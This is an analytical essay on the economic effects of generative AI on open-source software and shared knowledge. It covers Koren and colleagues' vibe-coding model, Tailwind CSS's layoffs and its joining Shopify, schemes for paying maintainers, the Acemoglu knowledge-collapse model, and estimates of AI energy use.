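Here ζ (zeta) is the productivity of AI-mediated use relative to direct use, and θ (theta) measures how readily people switch between the two. If ζ is 1.2 and θ is 3.5, ζ^θ is about 1.89, so the share v is 1.89 / 2.89, or about 65 per cent. Because people switch readily, small improvements in AI have a large effect on v. If ζ were 0.8, v would be only 31 per cent.

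Users gain from being able to choose whichever method suits them. On average, each package is worth

u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

times as much to them as before, which is about 1.35 in this example.

The number of published packages is proportional to the maintainer's reward per user. If that reward falls to a third, each package needs three times as many users to cover its costs, so the same number of users can support only a third as many packages. In the example, only 35 per cent of users still use packages directly, so the reward and the number of packages both fall to about 35 per cent of their former level.

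The overall effect on users depends on how easily one package can replace another. Under Koren and colleagues' central values for this and the model's other parameters, the smaller choice of packages alone would cut users' benefit to 49 per cent of its former level. Average quality also falls by 5 per cent, because developers start fewer projects and so have fewer good ones to publish. Multiplying 0.49 by 0.95 and by the gain of 1.35 gives about 0.63, so users end up 37 per cent worse off.

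The same formulas give very different results under other assumptions:

| | Packages | Average quality | Users' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only developers use AI | 100 | 104 | 104 |
| 65% of use is AI-mediated and brings maintainers nothing | 35 | 95 | 63 |
| 65% AI-mediated, reward per user at 80% of its old level | 80 | 102 | 119 |
| 65% AI-mediated, reward per user unchanged | 100 | 104 | 141 |

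Despite the paper's title, quality and users' welfare both rise in its model when only developers use AI, because developers can write packages more cheaply while their users still visit the documentation. The model therefore contradicts the claim that generative AI harms the commons uniformly, and supports the claim of net harm only under certain conditions.

Koren and colleagues treat this case as the short run, before other users switch to AI. If the short run lasted three years, anyone who counted only those years would find a gain and miss a large loss over the following decade.

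In the fourth row, whether the commons gains or loses depends on whether it is judged by its stock of packages or by its usefulness. There are a fifth fewer packages, but users are 19 per cent better off.

### The assumptions that decide the result

The most important assumption is that AI-mediated users bring maintainers no reward. When this assumption is relaxed, as in the last two rows of the table, the loss to users disappears.

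The result also holds only if people switch between direct and AI-mediated use of a package more readily than they switch between packages. If they do, AI cannot add enough value to each package to make up for the smaller choice of packages. In the example, AI would have to make each package slightly more than twice as valuable to do so. Koren and colleagues relied on field experiments with early coding assistants, which found productivity gains of only 26 to 56 per cent. Today's agents can do more. Workers in METR's May survey estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though people tend to overestimate such gains. The assumption is still reasonable, but less secure than it was when the paper appeared in January.

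The model also keeps the number of users fixed, and so leaves out people like the student in Bucharest, who could not have used a software package directly. If newcomers can use packages only through AI and bring maintainers nothing, about 65 of them for every 100 existing users would bring the total benefit in the example back to its old level. Each existing user would still be 37 per cent worse off, so the verdict would depend on whether the newcomers' gains can make up for those losses.

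The example also holds fixed the cost of publishing and maintaining a package, but false bug reports raise that cost and good AI review tools may lower it. If AI halved it, the number of packages would fall to 69 per cent of its old level rather than 35 per cent, and users' benefit would fall to 82 per cent rather than 63 per cent.

The welfare figures also leave out maintainers' losses, such as a job lost during the change. This is because developers in the model keep joining until the expected reward just covers their costs, so on average they gain nothing with or without AI.

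### What happened to Tailwind CSS

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, sold website templates and other products to people who discovered them through the free documentation. In January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. The founder, Adam Wathan, announced this while rejecting a proposal to make the documentation easier for language models to read. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Wathan said visits to the documentation had fallen about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80 per cent, although Tailwind was more popular than ever.

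This is good evidence that a package can gain users while its maintainers lose income. Koren and colleagues also found that Tailwind's downloads rose while people asked fewer public questions about it.

But lost visits alone may not explain the fall in revenue. Visits fell by 40 per cent and revenue by 80 per cent, so each visit brought in only a third as much as before. One likely reason is that AI tools can now produce page designs that people used to buy, though some sales may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI. If people no longer needed the templates, sending them back to the documentation would not help much.

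Sponsors soon came forward. PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* reports that Gumroad, which helps people sell their creative work online, joined a $5,000-a-month partnership tier. Google AI Studio, a tool that builds apps from written instructions, also became a partner, according to Tailwind CSS.

In September, Tailwind Labs joined Shopify, whose software runs online shops. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, put Tailwind's installations at more than 110 million a week. The same team will keep maintaining the code, which remains free under the MIT licence, but the company no longer sells its paid products to new customers.

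Tailwind's maintainers still have an income, even though the project no longer depends on turning readers of its documentation into customers. The basic version of the model leaves out this possibility. Shopify has a reason to pay because it relies on Tailwind in its products.

Front-End Fire's *Tailwind Has a New Home* (2026) describes the deal as one of a series of open-source "acquihires", in which a company buys a business largely to hire its staff. Few projects can expect a similar rescue. Koren and colleagues count almost 393,000 JavaScript projects that at least one other project depends on, and most of them are far less famous than Tailwind. Shopify could also lose interest. The licence would let other people continue developing the code, but they would have to find another way to pay for the work.

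### Other ways of paying maintainers

How much maintainers need to earn depends on what the payments are meant to preserve. With 65 per cent of use going through AI, the formulas give three different answers:

| To keep this at its old level | Reward per user must be at least |
|---|---|
| Number of published packages | 100% of its old level |
| Number of projects that developers start | 91% |
| Users' benefit | 63% |

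Koren and colleagues focus on the number of projects and conclude that pay must stay very close to its present level. But pay could fall by more than a third without leaving users worse off, because AI makes each remaining package more useful, which compensates them for some loss of choice.

Maintainers can get some income that doesn't depend on how people use their packages, such as grants, sponsorship and salaries. If α (alpha) is the share of the old reward that comes from such sources, and ρ (rho) is the fraction of the rest that maintainers lose when a user switches to AI, the reward per user becomes

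1 − (1 − α)ρv

times its old level. For example, if half the reward comes from grants and salaries and AI-mediated users bring in nothing else, the reward falls to 67 per cent. There would be a third fewer packages, but users would be about 5 per cent better off than without AI.

Developers could instead earn money from AI-mediated users. If these users are the only source of extra money, each must bring in at least 44 per cent as much as a direct user to leave users no worse off, and at least 87 per cent as much for developers to keep starting as many projects.

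Koren and colleagues suggest a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages. Coding assistants already identify the packages they import, so recording this use would be fairly cheap. The scheme would pay the maintainers of a popular package even if nobody visited its website. But if it counted installations, it would tempt people to install their own packages thousands of times, much as curl's bounty tempted people to send false reports. It would also pay little to a small project that a few people depend on heavily.

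Grants and salaries can support such projects, because a funder can judge a package by its importance rather than its popularity. Organisations already contribute $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly as their employees' time, according to a survey that Koren and colleagues cite. The assumption that all rewards come from direct users is therefore too pessimistic for open source as a whole, though it may be accurate for a small business like Tailwind Labs.

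Even before AI, maintainers earned only a small part of the value they created. The model implies that there were already too few packages, because developers ignore most of the benefit to users when they decide whether to start a project. Better pay could therefore make the commons larger than it was before AI.

### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers the broader danger that people will stop learning when AI gives them good advice. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms.

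A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor's own reward comes from treating the patient. If an AI agent gives good advice about the case, the doctor has less reason to study it and so contributes less to medical knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. The model measures the stock of it by its precision, X, which is higher when people's picture of the world contains less error. The next generation's stock follows from

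1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + new contributions) + change in the world

Suppose the change in the world is 1 and each generation contributes 0.5. A stock of 0.5 then stays at 0.5, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) + 1 = 2, and 1 / 2 = 0.5. If AI halves the contributions, the stock gradually falls to about 0.39. It may then fall further, because people who know less in general gain less from studying a case.

Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. Economists call this response an elasticity, and its critical value in the model is 4. At that level, a 10 per cent smaller reward would cut effort by about a third. Below 4, general knowledge shrinks but settles at some positive level. Above 4, it dwindles to nothing if it starts below a tipping point, or from any starting level if the AI is accurate enough.

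Welfare generally rises with the AI's accuracy at first and then falls, whether the elasticity is above or below 4. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". As in the vibe-coding model, people solve their own problems with AI and contribute less to what everyone shares. But paying maintainers would not prevent this decline, because the missing contributions would have come from people who have stopped studying.

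The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. This assumption is why, in the model, even extremely accurate AI eventually makes people worse off. It seems too strong, since a traveller can follow correct directions without understanding the map. Its defenders can reply that whoever gives the directions needs an up-to-date map, and that AI systems get much of their general knowledge from people.

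In the basic version, AI adds no general knowledge of its own. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that AlphaFold's predictions did add general knowledge. They also say that AI could help a programmer turn a one-off fix into public documentation, producing more shared knowledge with less effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In another version of their model, where AI makes discoveries, general knowledge never falls to zero but still declines as personal advice improves. This version raises the quality of advice while holding the rate of discovery fixed. If better AI improved both, general knowledge could increase.

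Nobody has measured the elasticity on which a complete collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between occupations, because licences, legal liability and reputation give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning. Stack Overflow's decline fits the first step of the model, but it doesn't show that people's total effort has fallen, since they may be reasoning in private. Kallel and El Louadi propose a more demanding test of the model, which predicts that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing.

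In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for treating each generation as separate. Real generations overlap, so older people can pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including this overlap would change the results about collapse.

The model's conclusions also depend on its time span. Acemoglu and colleagues compare policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so no finite period affects the result. A century of better medicine before a collapse would count for nothing. So would any losses during the temporary moratorium on AI agents that they suggest for rebuilding knowledge before a permanent cap on accuracy. Someone who gave most of the weight to the next hundred years could accept every equation and still prefer the century of better medicine or reject the moratorium.

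Capping accuracy would also be difficult, because no company wants to make its product worse. Improving how people share what they learn is a more attractive remedy. It raises welfare in the model at every level of AI accuracy, and is worth doing even if the fear of collapse proves wrong.

Other models are just as sensitive to their assumptions. Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, finds that AI steadily raises welfare if it causes little information pollution, but that its expansion eventually lowers welfare if pollution is high. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) predicts a loss for the most important kinds of tasks, because models can deteriorate when developers train them on earlier models' output. By contrast, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that AI systems trained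 on local or specialised information improve learning in every environment they consider. None of these papers measures AI's actual net effect, but together they show what researchers need to measure.

### Whether energy makes every use harmful

Every use of AI consumes energy, so someone defending the uniform claim might point to that. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave uses more than that in ten seconds. An average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1 per cent.

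Other estimates are similar or lower. Microsoft researchers give a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 (*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*). OpenAI has reported 0.34 and Google 0.24. Mytton warns in *Energy use of AI inference* that such figures are hard to compare because companies include different things. Google's figure is for the median text query in May 2025 (Sustainability by Numbers, *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, 2025), so it doesn't describe unusually long answers.

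Demanding tasks use much more energy. IntuitionLabs' *AI inference energy joules per task* reports that the Microsoft study put long reasoning responses at about 3.9 watt-hours, roughly thirteen times its median. Coding agents also use much more energy than chatbots, because they read more, compute for longer and write more. The energy used for a short chatbot answer is therefore a poor guide to the energy used in a long session of vibe coding.

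These numbers show that every use consumes resources, but the uniform claim is true only if every use does harm. If consuming any resources counted as harm, reading Wikipedia would harm the commons too, since its servers also run on electricity. If harm means that the losses exceed the gains, one worthwhile use is enough to refute the claim.

If generating a kilowatt-hour releases 400 grams of carbon dioxide and each tonne does $200 of damage, using 0.6 watt-hours does about 0.005 cents of climate damage. An agent that used a thousand times as much energy would do about five cents' worth. If the agent found a real bug in curl and saved a maintainer an hour, the benefit would be far larger.

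Tiny harms add up when a billion people cause them, but so do the benefits, so multiplying both by a billion does not change which is larger. The harm from energy use outweighs the benefit only where the benefit is close to zero. Possible examples are an AI search summary that nobody reads and a generated patch that its sender never checks, although the reviewer's lost time usually matters far more than the electricity.

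Energy matters more to the net claim because AI's consumption is growing fast. According to Ostrovsky, AI accounts for only a few per cent of American electricity use, but the power that data centres need has been roughly doubling every year. The damage can also be severe locally. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked near a data centre after its owner, xAI, installed gas turbines. The people who breathe that air may get little benefit from the models trained there, so a small national average does not show whether the arrangement is fair to them. Pollution controls or a grid connection would help them however the models are used.
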